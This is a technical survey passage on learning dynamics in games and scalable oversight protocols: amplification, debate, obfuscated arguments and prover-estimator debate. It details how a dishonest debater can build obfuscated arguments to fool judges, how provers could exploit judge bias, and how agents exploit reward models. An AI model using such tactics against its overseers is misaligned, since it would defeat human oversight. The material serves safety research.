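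The theorem assumes that each player uses every action that is a best reply at the equilibrium. This is true in almost all games. In version two it fails only at $q=1/3$ and $q=2/3$, where one hiding place gives the same payoff as honesty.

Giannou and colleagues give a more direct proof for learning in noisy steps. In matching pennies, the opponent's coin decides which of a player's two actions would have won, so every observed round shifts the player's mixture. A small enough neighbourhood of the equilibrium cannot contain a shift of that size. The proof needs observed payoffs that differ, so it does not directly cover version two, where a critic facing an honest prover always observes a payoff of 0. The honest equilibria in version two fail because each has other equilibria arbitrarily close to it, so a critic nudged from 0.50 to 0.51 stays there.

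Designers who need a mixed equilibrium can still use an optimistic learning rule, which these theorems don't cover, or rely on average play. For ordinary learners to stay at an honest equilibrium despite disturbances, designers need to make that equilibrium strict.

### Learning without seeing the other players' payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if it does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) proves that no such rule always converges to Nash equilibrium, even when every game considered has a single equilibrium. The theorem does not apply to methods designed for zero-sum games, where a player can infer the opponent's payoffs from its own. It matters more when a protocol gives its participants separate rewards.

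Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, retell the proof of a related result: no rule always leads players to a pure equilibrium if they remember only the last round and can't see each other's payoffs. Imagine a game with four players, two actions each, and a pure equilibrium. Suppose it also has a cycle of action combinations, and at each one exactly one player wants to switch. Take a combination where that player is Carol. If Carol's payoffs were different, the same combination could be the game's only equilibrium, and a rule that always finds equilibria would have to keep everybody else in place there. The others can't see Carol's payoffs, so they also stay in place in the original game. Only Carol can move, and her move leads to the next combination in the cycle. The same argument applies there, so play that starts in the cycle never reaches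 the equilibrium.

A little more memory removes this obstacle. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember two rounds can always reach a pure equilibrium if one exists. For example, each player could repeat its action if the last two rounds were identical and it has nothing to gain by switching, and otherwise choose at random. Once the players happen to play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, none of them switches again. Because this search is random, it would take far too long for debaters choosing among $2^{1000}$ arguments.

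Johnston and colleagues study how common the troublesome games are among games without ties, where no player is indifferent between two of its actions once the others' actions are fixed. A game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and players who switch one at a time to their best replies can reach every pure equilibrium from any combination of actions that is not one. Among games without ties that have $n$ players and a pure equilibrium, the fraction that are not connected is at most $e^{-cn}$ for some constant $c>0$, as long as no player has more than some constant multiple of $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ actions.

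This is because, with many players, a typical combination has many arrows leading in and many leading out. Nearly all combinations therefore belong to one large cluster in which each can reach every other, and the few that remain usually connect to it. In a connected game, players can reach an equilibrium by following a very simple rule. In each round, every player switches to its best reply to the last round with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats its action. Eventually the players happen to move one at a time along a path to an equilibrium, where they stay.

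Most debates have two players and an enormous number of possible arguments, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires. In a companion paper, Johnston and colleagues find that when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows, the fraction of connected games stays below one in the limit. They also note that sequential games often have ties, as version two does whenever the prover is honest. The theorem also applies only to games with a pure equilibrium, which version two and about 37% of large games drawn at random lack. It does not establish how long convergence takes, and the researchers expect the time to grow exponentially for the simple rule.

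### A loop of equilibria and the cost of a step

The impossibility theorem of Milionis and colleagues holds whatever the players can see. It concerns a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. Under any deterministic rule without memory, some strategies must stay away from that loop, because the space has no hole and a continuous process can't shrink it onto a loop, which has one. In the same way, a rubber disc can't shrink onto its own rim without tearing.

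Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that this proof relies on a demanding definition of convergence, under which play must approach the loop as a whole. If play only has to end at some equilibrium from every starting point, every game has a suitable rule, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. The theorem therefore does not mean that every rule has starting points from which play never settles at an equilibrium.

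The straight-line rule fails the stricter definition because of drift. If the rule rests at every equilibrium it meets, tiny disturbances can carry play along the loop to the far side without resistance. One more disturbance then pushes play off the loop, and the rule brings it back through strategies that are not equilibria. Version two allows a similar circuit, in which the critic drifts past the safe range, a wave of lying follows, and the critic returns.

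Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to ε-Nash equilibria for ε up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, so tolerating small errors does not avoid the problem. The extended theorem also holds under small changes to the payoffs.

The straight-line rule has a more practical fault, because it requires players to know where the equilibrium is. Finding one is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, and no known algorithm solves these quickly in general. Biggar and colleagues prove that computing even a single step of the rule is just as hard. This is because a step can be extended into a line, and they describe a fast way to find any equilibria on a given line.

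They conjecture that if any rule that always converges had steps that were quick to compute, every problem in PPAD would have a fast algorithm. This does not follow from the known difficulty of finding equilibria, because a rule might need exponentially many quick steps. They prove a weaker version for rules with a quickly computable measure of progress that improves at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If such a rule existed, PPAD would equal CLS, a class within PPAD that most researchers think is strictly smaller.

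The full conjecture remains open, and Biggar and colleagues explain why the usual method of proof is unlikely to settle it. In such a proof, one would query a supposedly convergent rule at many points and use the answers to locate an equilibrium. But the answers could be tiny steps of a standard rule that anyone can compute, with convergent behaviour coming later, so they would reveal nothing new.

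Symmetric debate avoids this barrier in principle, because linear programming can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. In practice, the table has a row for every possible argument, which makes it too large to solve this way.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

Game theorists use refinements to discard equilibria that rest on implausible behaviour. Subgame perfection, for example, requires strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that equilibrium play never reaches. Learners get little practice in those subgames, so it is not clear that learning favours the refined equilibria.

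A small version of the ultimatum game shows the difficulty. A proposer divides four coins with a responder. A fair offer gives each player two coins, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer three coins and the responder one, but if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. One coin is better than none, so in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the proposer makes the low offer and the responder accepts it. But the fair offer is also part of a Nash equilibrium if the responder would reject a low offer with probability at least 1/3. The responder loses nothing by making this threat, since the proposer never tests it.

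Rejecting low offers is weakly dominated, meaning that it is never better than accepting them and sometimes worse. Let $x$ be the share of proposers who make low offers and $y$ the share of responders who would accept one. Under the replicator dynamics,

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(3y-2), \qquad \dot y = x\,y(1-y).$$

Acceptance of low offers never becomes less common, but it spreads more slowly as low offers become rarer, because its advantage over rejection shrinks. While fewer than 2/3 of responders accept, low offers earn less than fair ones and become rarer. The outcome therefore depends on whether acceptance passes 2/3 before low offers disappear. If 30% of proposers start with low offers and 30% of responders would accept them, low offers vanish when acceptance has reached only 38%, and the remaining 62% of responders would still reject a low offer but no longer receive any. If acceptance starts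 above about 42% instead, it passes 2/3 and low offers take over.

The fair equilibria are vulnerable to drift, like the honest ones in version two. Every mistaken low offer raises acceptance a little and nothing lowers it, so rare mistakes by proposers alone would eventually destroy these equilibria. *Learning to be imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) argues that responders make more mistakes than proposers, because a responder who rarely receives a low offer loses almost nothing by planning to reject it and so has little reason to correct the plan. The paper shows that with this kind of noise, learning readily leads to Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect.

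The difference in noise has to be substantial. Suppose random experimentation slowly pushes each population towards an even split between its two strategies. If it acts equally strongly on both populations, the share of responders who accept low offers rises above 2/3 and low offers take over. If it acts ten times as strongly on responders, play can settle where nearly all offers are fair and about 47% of responders would reject a low one. The fair outcome survives only when the ratio is above about six, provided the noise is weak overall.

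A real proposer could make many offers. According to *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game*, the full game contains a smaller game of this type for each of its imperfect equilibria. A simplified game can mislead when analysed alone, so the analysis has to relate the behaviour of the smaller games explicitly to the full game.

### Backward induction in longer games

The subgame-perfect equilibrium of the two-offer game is strict, so learners who come close to it stay there. This strictness is special to very short games. In a longer game, equilibrium play usually leaves some branches unvisited, and a player's plans for those branches do not affect its payoff. The equilibrium found by backward induction, which works out optimal play from the last move to the first, then involves the same kind of indifference as the honest critic's.

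Cressman and Schlag (1998) found in *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction* that, under the replicator dynamics, the backward-induction outcome is stable in simple games but can be unstable in more complicated ones.

Hart (2002), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In his model, a separate population plays at each decision point. Mutations are rare, but the populations are so large that mutants keep appearing everywhere, which keeps every branch in use. Play then spends almost all of its time near the backward-induction equilibrium. This is consistent with the result for noisy responders, because Hart does not assume that some populations are much noisier than others.

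In a debate, subgame perfection would require the critic to respond well to lies that an honest prover never tells. Hart's result suggests that training can teach the critic to do this if such lies keep appearing, and the ultimatum game illustrates how this learning can fail when they become too rare.

### Stable sets of equilibria

The exact probability with which an honest critic checks may not matter as long as it stays in the safe range. A designer might therefore be satisfied if learning returned to the set of honest equilibria after a disturbance, even if not to the same point.

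*Evolutionary Selection in Normal-Form Games* (Ritzberger and Weibull, 1995) characterises stable sets that contain every mixture of a chosen group of actions for each player. The key condition is that the group is closed under better replies, so any player who steps outside it alone loses. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) proves that the same condition is necessary and sufficient for such a set to be stable and attracting under regularized learning. Multiplicative weights approaches the set at a geometric rate. Rules with a quadratic penalty reach it in finitely many rounds, even with bandit feedback.

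A strict equilibrium is the smallest set of this kind. In version two, only the whole game qualifies, so the condition does not protect honesty. A set containing honesty and both checking choices must also contain both lies, which makes it the whole game. This is because a flaw in place 2 does better than honesty if the critic always checks place 1, and a flaw in place 1 does better if the critic always checks place 2.

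Demichelis and Ritzberger (2003), in *From Evolutionary to Strategic Stability*, study the connected pieces of the equilibrium set using index theory, as Milionis and colleagues note. The theory assigns each piece an integer, called its index. These indices add up to 1, and a strict equilibrium has index 1. A piece can be asymptotically stable under some dynamics in a broad class only if its index equals its Euler characteristic, a number that describes its shape. The Euler characteristic is 1 for a point or a line segment and 0 for a loop.

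| Connected piece of the equilibrium set | Index | Euler characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Version two: honest prover, critic in the safe range | 1 | 1 |
| Two-offer game: low offer, accepted | 1 | 1 |
| Two-offer game: fair offer backed by a threat | 0 | 1 |
| Rock-paper-scissors variant: loop of equilibria | 1 | 0 |

The honest equilibria pass this test because they are the only equilibria of version two and form a segment. The fair offers fail it because the strict equilibrium already accounts for the total of 1. This agrees with the replicator equations, in which stray low offers always push acceptance in the same direction.

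Passing the test means only that some dynamics might work, and regularized learning with an entropy penalty is not one of them. Flokas and colleagues prove that every asymptotically stable set under such learning contains at least one combination of pure strategies, but every honest equilibrium in version two has a critic that randomises. Learning stalls when the prover has given up lying completely. If the critic then checks place 1 with probability 0.7, neither player moves, although the prover would gain by hiding a flaw in place 2. If the prover instead moved gradually towards its best reply, even one it had never used, it would begin to hide flaws in place 2, and the critic would have a reason to return to the safe range.

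## Recursive oversight and obfuscated arguments

In the hidden-flaw game, a critic who looks in the right place always recognises the flaw. But many real answers are so long or technical that a person can't check even one part without help. Recursive protocols split a hard question into easier ones, and AI systems help with the parts until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

### Training towards a fixed point

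Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a question into subquestions, gives these to copies of the current model $X$, and combines the answers. Developers then train $X$ to predict the answers of this whole team, written $\text{Amplify}(X)$. A better model makes a better team, which sets a new target. Training can come to rest only at a fixed point,

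$$X = \text{Amplify}(X),$$

where the model alone already gives the answers that the person would give with its help.

The model has no opponent, so the fixed point takes the place of an equilibrium. If every subquestion is easier than the question it came from, there is only one fixed point, because the person answers the easiest questions alone, those answers determine the answers to the next-easiest questions, and so on. Training follows the same order. The model begins with random answers, learns to copy what the person can do unaided, and then moves on to harder questions. Beth Barnes, who tested debate with human participants, explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that each new model imitates a tree of helpers one level deeper than the last.

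*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes recursive reward modelling, in which each agent helps a person evaluate the next agent's work instead of helping to answer questions. For example, assistants could help the person judge a novel by summarising the plot and checking the spelling. The next agent then learns to maximise rewards based on this assisted judgement.

This makes mistakes in the judgement more dangerous. A model trained by imitation copies its teacher's mistakes, whereas training for reward favours whatever behaviour exploits them. The paper reproduces an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its true game score collapsed.

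### How errors grow and shrink

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose an answer is correct only if both of its sub-answers are, and the person combines them perfectly. If each sub-answer is independently wrong 5% of the time, the answer is wrong with probability $1-0.95^2$, or 9.75%. With three levels, all eight answers at the bottom have to be right, and the error rate is about 34%.

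Voting can reverse this growth. A majority of three independent answers is wrong only if at least two of them are, which cuts 5% to about 0.7%. If the person takes such a vote on both sub-answers, an error rate of $e$ at one level becomes

$$e' = 1-(1-3e^2+2e^3)^2$$

at the next. An initial 5% falls to 1.4% and then to 0.12%, but an initial 25% rises to 29% and then to 36%. The dividing line is at about 20%. In practice each model also copies its target imperfectly. If this adds 1% at every level, voting holds the total near 1.1%, whereas without voting it keeps growing.

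However, copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote cannot correct a mistake that all the voters share. Suppose four of the five percentage points of error come from questions that every copy gets wrong. Voting then reduces the error rate only to about 4%, and three levels bring it back up to 28%. Correlation between the two different sub-answers does less harm, because if they always fail together, the combined answer is wrong only 5% of the time.

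Comparing answers can correct some mistakes that all copies of a model share. In one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, the model has to find the shortest path through a network of points. The procedure asks the model for the first step, draws a second suggestion either from the model or at random, and keeps whichever step leads closer to the goal. A random suggestion can expose a shared error, as long as the model judges distances well enough.

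Each level's learning also changes the questions that other levels receive. In another task, the model learns to apply a fixed shuffle of 64 items many times. To find where an item ends up after 12 shuffles, the procedure uses one question to find its position after six, and a second to find where an item in that position goes after six more. If the first answer is wrong, the second question starts from the wrong position. That question still resembles those in training, but in open-ended work a wrong answer could lead to questions unlike any in training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests training all the levels together, so that each is trained on the questions it will actually receive.

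Christiano and colleagues trained a second network to predict how the questioner splits questions and combines answers, and had to keep updating it as the model's answers changed. They also computed the training targets with a running average of the model's recent weights, which made the targets change more slowly and seemed to steady training in early experiments. The model learned all five toy tasks almost as quickly as it did from correct answers. But the questioner was a hand-written program instead of a person, and the researchers chose training questions that covered every subquestion.

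In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how often oversight would succeed in a longer chain, where each model oversees a somewhat stronger one. They measure how often overseers win single games against stronger models and multiply the success rates of the steps, which treats the steps as independent. For a total gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, their estimates range from 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company to 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. They prompted fixed models to oversee or deceive and did not train them on the results, so the win rates do not show what would happen once a model had adapted to its overseer.

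### Human debaters and changing rules

Recursive debate relies on an opponent to find errors, just as Bob traced Alice's false count of primes down to a single number. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe tests of this idea at OpenAI in 2019 with people as debaters. One debater defended the correct answer to a tricky physics question and the other defended a wrong one. For example, they debated whether the water level in a glass changes when an ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The team wanted judges without the debaters' expertise to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

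The researchers looked for ways in which the dishonest debater could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and tried again.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Evade questions and change the subject | Debaters make short, separate claims, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Use a phrase in two senses | The opponent may question a copy of the debater that has not seen the later debate |
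| Build a misleading argument from true claims | Debaters may also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Stall by returning to the same question | Debaters pay a small part of their score to choose the next branch |
| Overstate a probability | A scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities |

The second change, cross-examination, may make training unstable, because a debater has to be consistent with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they choose the same move, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team randomises, its members often choose different moves, so each team does best by always playing one move. The other team can then beat that move, so the game has no equilibrium.

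### Flaws that neither debater can find

None of these changes stopped dishonest debaters from using obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a false argument with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, although both may know that it exists. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that a dishonest debater can often build one.

Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim $F$. It picks a statement $A$ that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these is false, but an opponent who does not know whether $A$ is true cannot tell which. The debater then defends each assertion the same way, using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. An honest opponent who guesses at every branch has one chance in 1,024 of reaching it.

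In the hidden-flaw game with $N$ equally likely hiding places instead of two, a lying prover earns $1-3/N$ on average against a critic who checks one place at random. This is −0.5 for two places but positive for more than three, and honesty, which earns 0, is then no longer an equilibrium. To deter lying with 1,024 places, the penalty for a discovered flaw would have to be more than 1,023 times the reward for a successful lie. With that penalty, if the judge wrongly found a flaw in 1% of honest arguments, honest provers would lose about ten times the reward for a successful lie on average.

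In the human debates, an argument stood unless the opponent could show where it failed. Dropping this rule would not have helped, because honest arguments were long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. An honest debater has to object that an obfuscated argument must contain an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long honest argument. Checking a few claims rarely shows which argument is flawed, since almost all the claims in the obfuscated one are true. An experienced physicist may sense that the obfuscated argument takes a strange route, but cannot easily justify that intuition to a layperson.

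Barnes and Christiano could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying. In the discussion below *Debate update*, Barnes acknowledged that the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. She also said that amplification has an equivalent problem. If a person splits a question into parts that the model cannot answer, the result may be wrong, and people cannot always tell it from a sound answer without examining the whole tree of subquestions.

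### The primality example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, is prime. A computer can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, $2^{14}$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15, but would leave 1 if 15 were prime. The honest debater applies such a test to RSA-2048 and proves that the test is reliable.

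The dishonest debater answers that the number is prime. Every number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the debater makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number $X$.
2. It has no prime factor from $X$ up to its square root.

The debater chooses $X$ so that the factor seems equally likely to be in either range. (In Barnes and Christiano's version the second claim covers all factors above $X$, but then one claim is obviously false, because RSA-2048 has a prime factor on each side of its square root.)

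The honest debater knows that one claim is false but not which one. If it could always tell which, about 1,000 rounds of halving the range would reveal the factor, but widely used encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring numbers this large.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular argument to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that errors in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence than failing to find a factor. They saw no such difference in their physics arguments.

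The same tactic can defeat the honest side in the debate about counting primes. Suppose Alice overstates the total by 64. Bob knows the correct total, but neither of them can count exactly within large ranges. Alice spreads the excess evenly over both halves at each split, so after six splits each range is only one too high. After that, each split leaves the error in only one half, and Bob has to guess which. If ten more splits remain before the range is small enough to count, he has one chance in 1,024 of finding the error.

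Irving and colleagues proved that honesty wins when debaters have no computational limits and can always find the false half of an argument. Limited debaters can't rely on finding it, so their game can have different equilibria. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited, people can essentially trust a conclusion only if its full argument is short enough for the debaters to write out.

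Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2026 that, because obfuscation emerged in these experiments, learning is likely to lead to it in some settings. The experiments are only indirect evidence, since the participants were deliberately trying to break the rules. Training by reward would still reinforce an obfuscated argument that happened to win. It might also have difficulty making a dishonest debater honest again, because the judge may reward complete honesty without rewarding a debater for becoming slightly less dishonest, a concern that Barnes and colleagues raise. Buhl and colleagues' safety argument has as a key assumption that there are no obfuscated arguments.

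### What doubly-efficient debate gives up

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restores the guarantee for limited debaters by abandoning recursion. In its simplest protocol for long computations, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A false conclusion requires at least one false step, which an honest opponent can find by reading the argument. So the honest side wins with a realistic amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the primality debate, the liar would have to write out a search through all possible factors, which would be impossibly long.

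The protocol works only when a debater can write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be far longer than the AI system's own computation. If its length grew with the cube of the computation's length, for instance, 10,000 steps would become a trillion.

Human judgement adds a further difficulty because people disagree. In the version for uncertain judgements, a debater states how likely a person is to accept a step. For example, in a review of research on caffeine and learning, the debater estimates a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the debater wins if the proportion who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

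Small errors in many such estimates could add up, so the theorem requires that the conclusion not be too sensitive to them. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by at most $K\delta$. The number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$ but not with the length of the argument. However, the published constants are so large that settling one objection takes roughly 20 million judgements even when $K=1$, so developers could not use the protocol as written. The proof also assumes that debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and it leaves open what happens if the judges are systematically wrong about some questions.

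The protocol uses two competing debaters because the main theorems about checking a single prover fail when the reasoning depends on human judgements that nobody can reduce to explicit rules. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that depend on such judgements, which would remove the contest between two learners. Prover–estimator debate keeps both debaters and restores recursion, but requires arguments that remain valid when the probabilities of their subclaims change slightly.

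## Prover–estimator debate: a leader trained against a follower

An obfuscated argument defeats a critic that has to name the false subclaim. Prover–estimator debate removes that requirement. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, a prover gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims, and an estimator only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then has to find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator wins.

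### One debate, step by step

Suppose the question is whether a statistical method suits a certain kind of data, and everyone has agreed to accept the answer most published papers support.

1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a provisional answer with that probability. The prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its own answer.
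2. The prover declares the estimate too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims, such as "this paper is sound and supports the method".
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. It may link them, for instance by treating two papers from one laboratory as probably both right or both wrong.
4. The protocol draws true-or-false answers from those probabilities and combines them by the agreed rule, here a majority vote. It compares the result with the estimator's earlier estimate and pays the prover for having declared the right direction.
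5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
6. After $d$ splits, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

Let $p_k$ be the estimate under dispute, $m_k$ the combined draw (1 for true, 0 for false) and $s_k$ the prover's declaration (+1 for too low, −1 for too high, 0 for about right). The rounds count down from $k=d$ to $k=0$, and in round $k$ the prover earns

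$$\rho^{-k}\,s_k\,(m_k-p_k),$$

while the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round the person's verdict takes the place of $m_0$. The reward for the initial answer is $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, so the stakes grow by a factor of ρ at every step.

If the estimator first gave a claim a probability of 0.3 and its probabilities for the subclaims imply 0.8, a prover that declared the estimate too low earns an average of $0.5\rho^{-k}$. A prover that guesses the direction at random earns an average of zero.

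### Stable arguments

The factor ρ measures how sensitive an argument is to mistakes in its parts. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion of a ρ-stable argument is wrong with probability at most ρδ.

Li and colleagues give the example of a majority vote in which two thirds of the votes support the conclusion, so ρ = 4. If 60 of 90 papers support the method, overturning the majority requires at least 15 of those 60 to be wrong. If each is wrong with probability δ, the expected number of wrong papers is 60δ, so the probability that 15 or more are wrong is at most 60δ/15, or 4δ. The estimator can reach this limit by assigning probability 4δ to a random quarter of the supporting papers all being wrong together.

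Closer votes are less stable. If only 50 of 99 papers support the method, one mistake overturns the result and ρ is 50. In a proof with ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10.

Stability here describes an argument, not a learning process. A debate can use perfectly stable arguments while the debaters' training cycles or drifts.

The rewards have to grow because an estimator can hide a large lie by spreading it over many subclaims. Suppose ρ is 4, there are three splits, and the estimator gives a true answer a probability of 0.36, which is 0.64 too low. It can support this estimate with subclaim probabilities that are each only 0.16 too low, and it can do the same at the next split.

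| Stage | Size of reward | Estimator's error on the claim | Estimator's gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | 1/256 | 0.64 | +0.0025 |
| First split | 1/64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Second split | 1/16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Third split | 1/4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Human check | 1 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The estimator saves 0.0025 at the start and loses 0.01 at the end. If every stage carried a reward of 1, it would save 0.64 at the start and still lose only 0.01 at the end, so it would gain by lying.

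### What the theorems guarantee

By the completeness theorem, an honest prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, however powerful the estimator is, if the arguments are ρ-stable and the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it introduces.

Soundness concerns dishonest provers. For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average payoff below

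$$\frac{\Pr[\text{prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where η can be as small as the designer likes, at the cost of a larger estimator. This holds even if the prover's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Suppose a prover splits a false claim into 1,024 subclaims, only one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Its probabilities are consistent with the original claim being false, and whichever subclaim the prover picks, the estimate is right on average.

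The two results together imply that a prover that moves first does best by being right. Let ε be a small tolerance, and suppose each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most a fraction ε of questions. Honesty then earns at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. A prover that is wrong on a fraction γ of questions earns at most $(1-\gamma)/\rho^{d+1}+\eta+\alpha$ if the estimator is within α of its best reply. At an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, switching to honesty gains the prover at most α, so

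$$\gamma\le 2\varepsilon+(\eta+2\alpha)\,\rho^{d+1}.$$

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set η to $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ and require α to be smaller than η. The prover is then correct on more than a $1-5\varepsilon$ fraction of questions.

As Li and colleagues point out, this is an average over questions, so it does not ensure that honesty is the best strategy on any particular one. A prover that is right on 95% of questions could still be wrong on the most important ones.

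The final check also has to be reliable. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post that introduced the protocol, Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people always rate negatively worded claims as improbable. The prover could write subclaims that trigger this bias, and the estimator would then have to contradict either the human judge or its own earlier estimates. Irving agreed that systematic bias can break the method even before training is considered.

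### Which arguments the protocol excludes

An honest prover with an unstable argument can lose, because the estimator can spread its doubts too thinly for the prover to exploit them. Barnes wrote in the same discussion that the protocol does not solve her original examples of obfuscated arguments. Her problem was to distinguish good long arguments from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can always avoid being fooled without doing so, by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

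Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each basic claim, because a majority vote over the evidence tolerates individual mistakes. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent. If the 60 papers all rely on one faulty dataset, the vote is stable but its conclusion may be false. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often real questions have stable arguments.

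### The 2026 correction

The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the earlier preprint and changes which estimate the protocol carries into the next round. In the earlier rules, the estimator judged the subclaims one at a time, giving each a probability conditional on the answers drawn for the previous ones. The prover then disputed one of these conditional probabilities. In the revised proofs, the estimator gives a joint distribution over all the sub-answers, and the prover disputes a subclaim's overall probability.

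For example, suppose a prover splits a false claim into four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. A sensible estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. Under the earlier rules, the draw marks the first three subclaims as true a quarter of the time. The estimator must then conclude that the fourth is false and give it a probability of 0. But the random draw revealed nothing about the real subclaims, so the fourth is still true 75% of the time. The prover can pick it, declare the estimate too low and collect a large reward for a false argument.

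The estimator could ignore the earlier draws and say 75% every time. Its estimates would then imply a 32% chance that all four subclaims are true, although it knows one is false, and the prover could exploit that inconsistency instead. With overall probabilities, the estimator can link the subclaims and still defend 75% for each.

The revision also changes the meaning of stability. The earlier definition required the conclusion's error to be smaller than the errors in the individual estimates. Barnes noted that this ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The revised definition allows these arguments by letting ρ be larger than 1, but they reduce the honest prover's guaranteed payoff. With ten necessary steps at each of three levels, that payoff is only 1/10,000. The revision also lowers the guaranteed accuracy at equilibrium from $1-4\varepsilon$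 to $1-5\varepsilon$.

### Why the prover has to lead

An honest prover can commit to its strategy in advance because honesty works against every estimator. The soundness proof constructs a separate estimator for each prover after that prover's strategy is fixed, so it doesn't provide a single estimator strategy that works against every prover.

The estimator starts by assigning equal probability to every possible set of sub-answers. The next step is to find a test, built from the fixed prover's responses, that distinguishes these probabilities from the truth on average. The probabilities are then shifted to defeat that test, and the process repeats until no such test remains. The shifts are steps of online gradient descent, a no-regret method whose regret bound limits how many are needed. The resulting estimator reproduces these steps by querying the prover, so it needs only moderately more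 computation than the prover.

Nobody can run this procedure, because each step compares the estimates with the correct answers, which the debate is supposed to discover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and use the procedure only to prove that a suitable estimator exists. In practice, the estimator has to be trained on the rewards of actual debates, and the regret bound does not guarantee that training will find a suitable one.

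The order of moves does not affect the value of an ordinary zero-sum game in which both players can randomise freely. It can matter here because each side chooses a single function from a limited set, and the estimator's function is built from the prover's. If the prover changes, the new version may find patterns that distinguish the estimates from the truth, which the earlier version could not do.

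The estimator also needs access to what the prover knows. Irving explained in the discussion that the theory models two systems with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one language model. He suggested letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or its context. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may be able to find arguments that the estimator cannot defend against.

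### How close training has to come

With ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is $1/4^4$, or 1/256. For a guarantee of 95% correct answers, ε has to be 0.01, so training must reach the equilibrium to within

$$\alpha<\frac{0.01}{256}\approx 0.00004,$$

although a single debate can pay up to about 1.

A lying prover can make up for lost reward by exploiting small errors in the estimator's probabilities. Suppose it gives up the whole 1/256 but can find final subclaims on which the estimator's probability is off by 0.4 percentage points in a direction the prover can predict. The human check then gives the prover an average reward of about 0.004, as much as honesty would have earned.

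The estimator's guaranteed size is also large. It grows in proportion to

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

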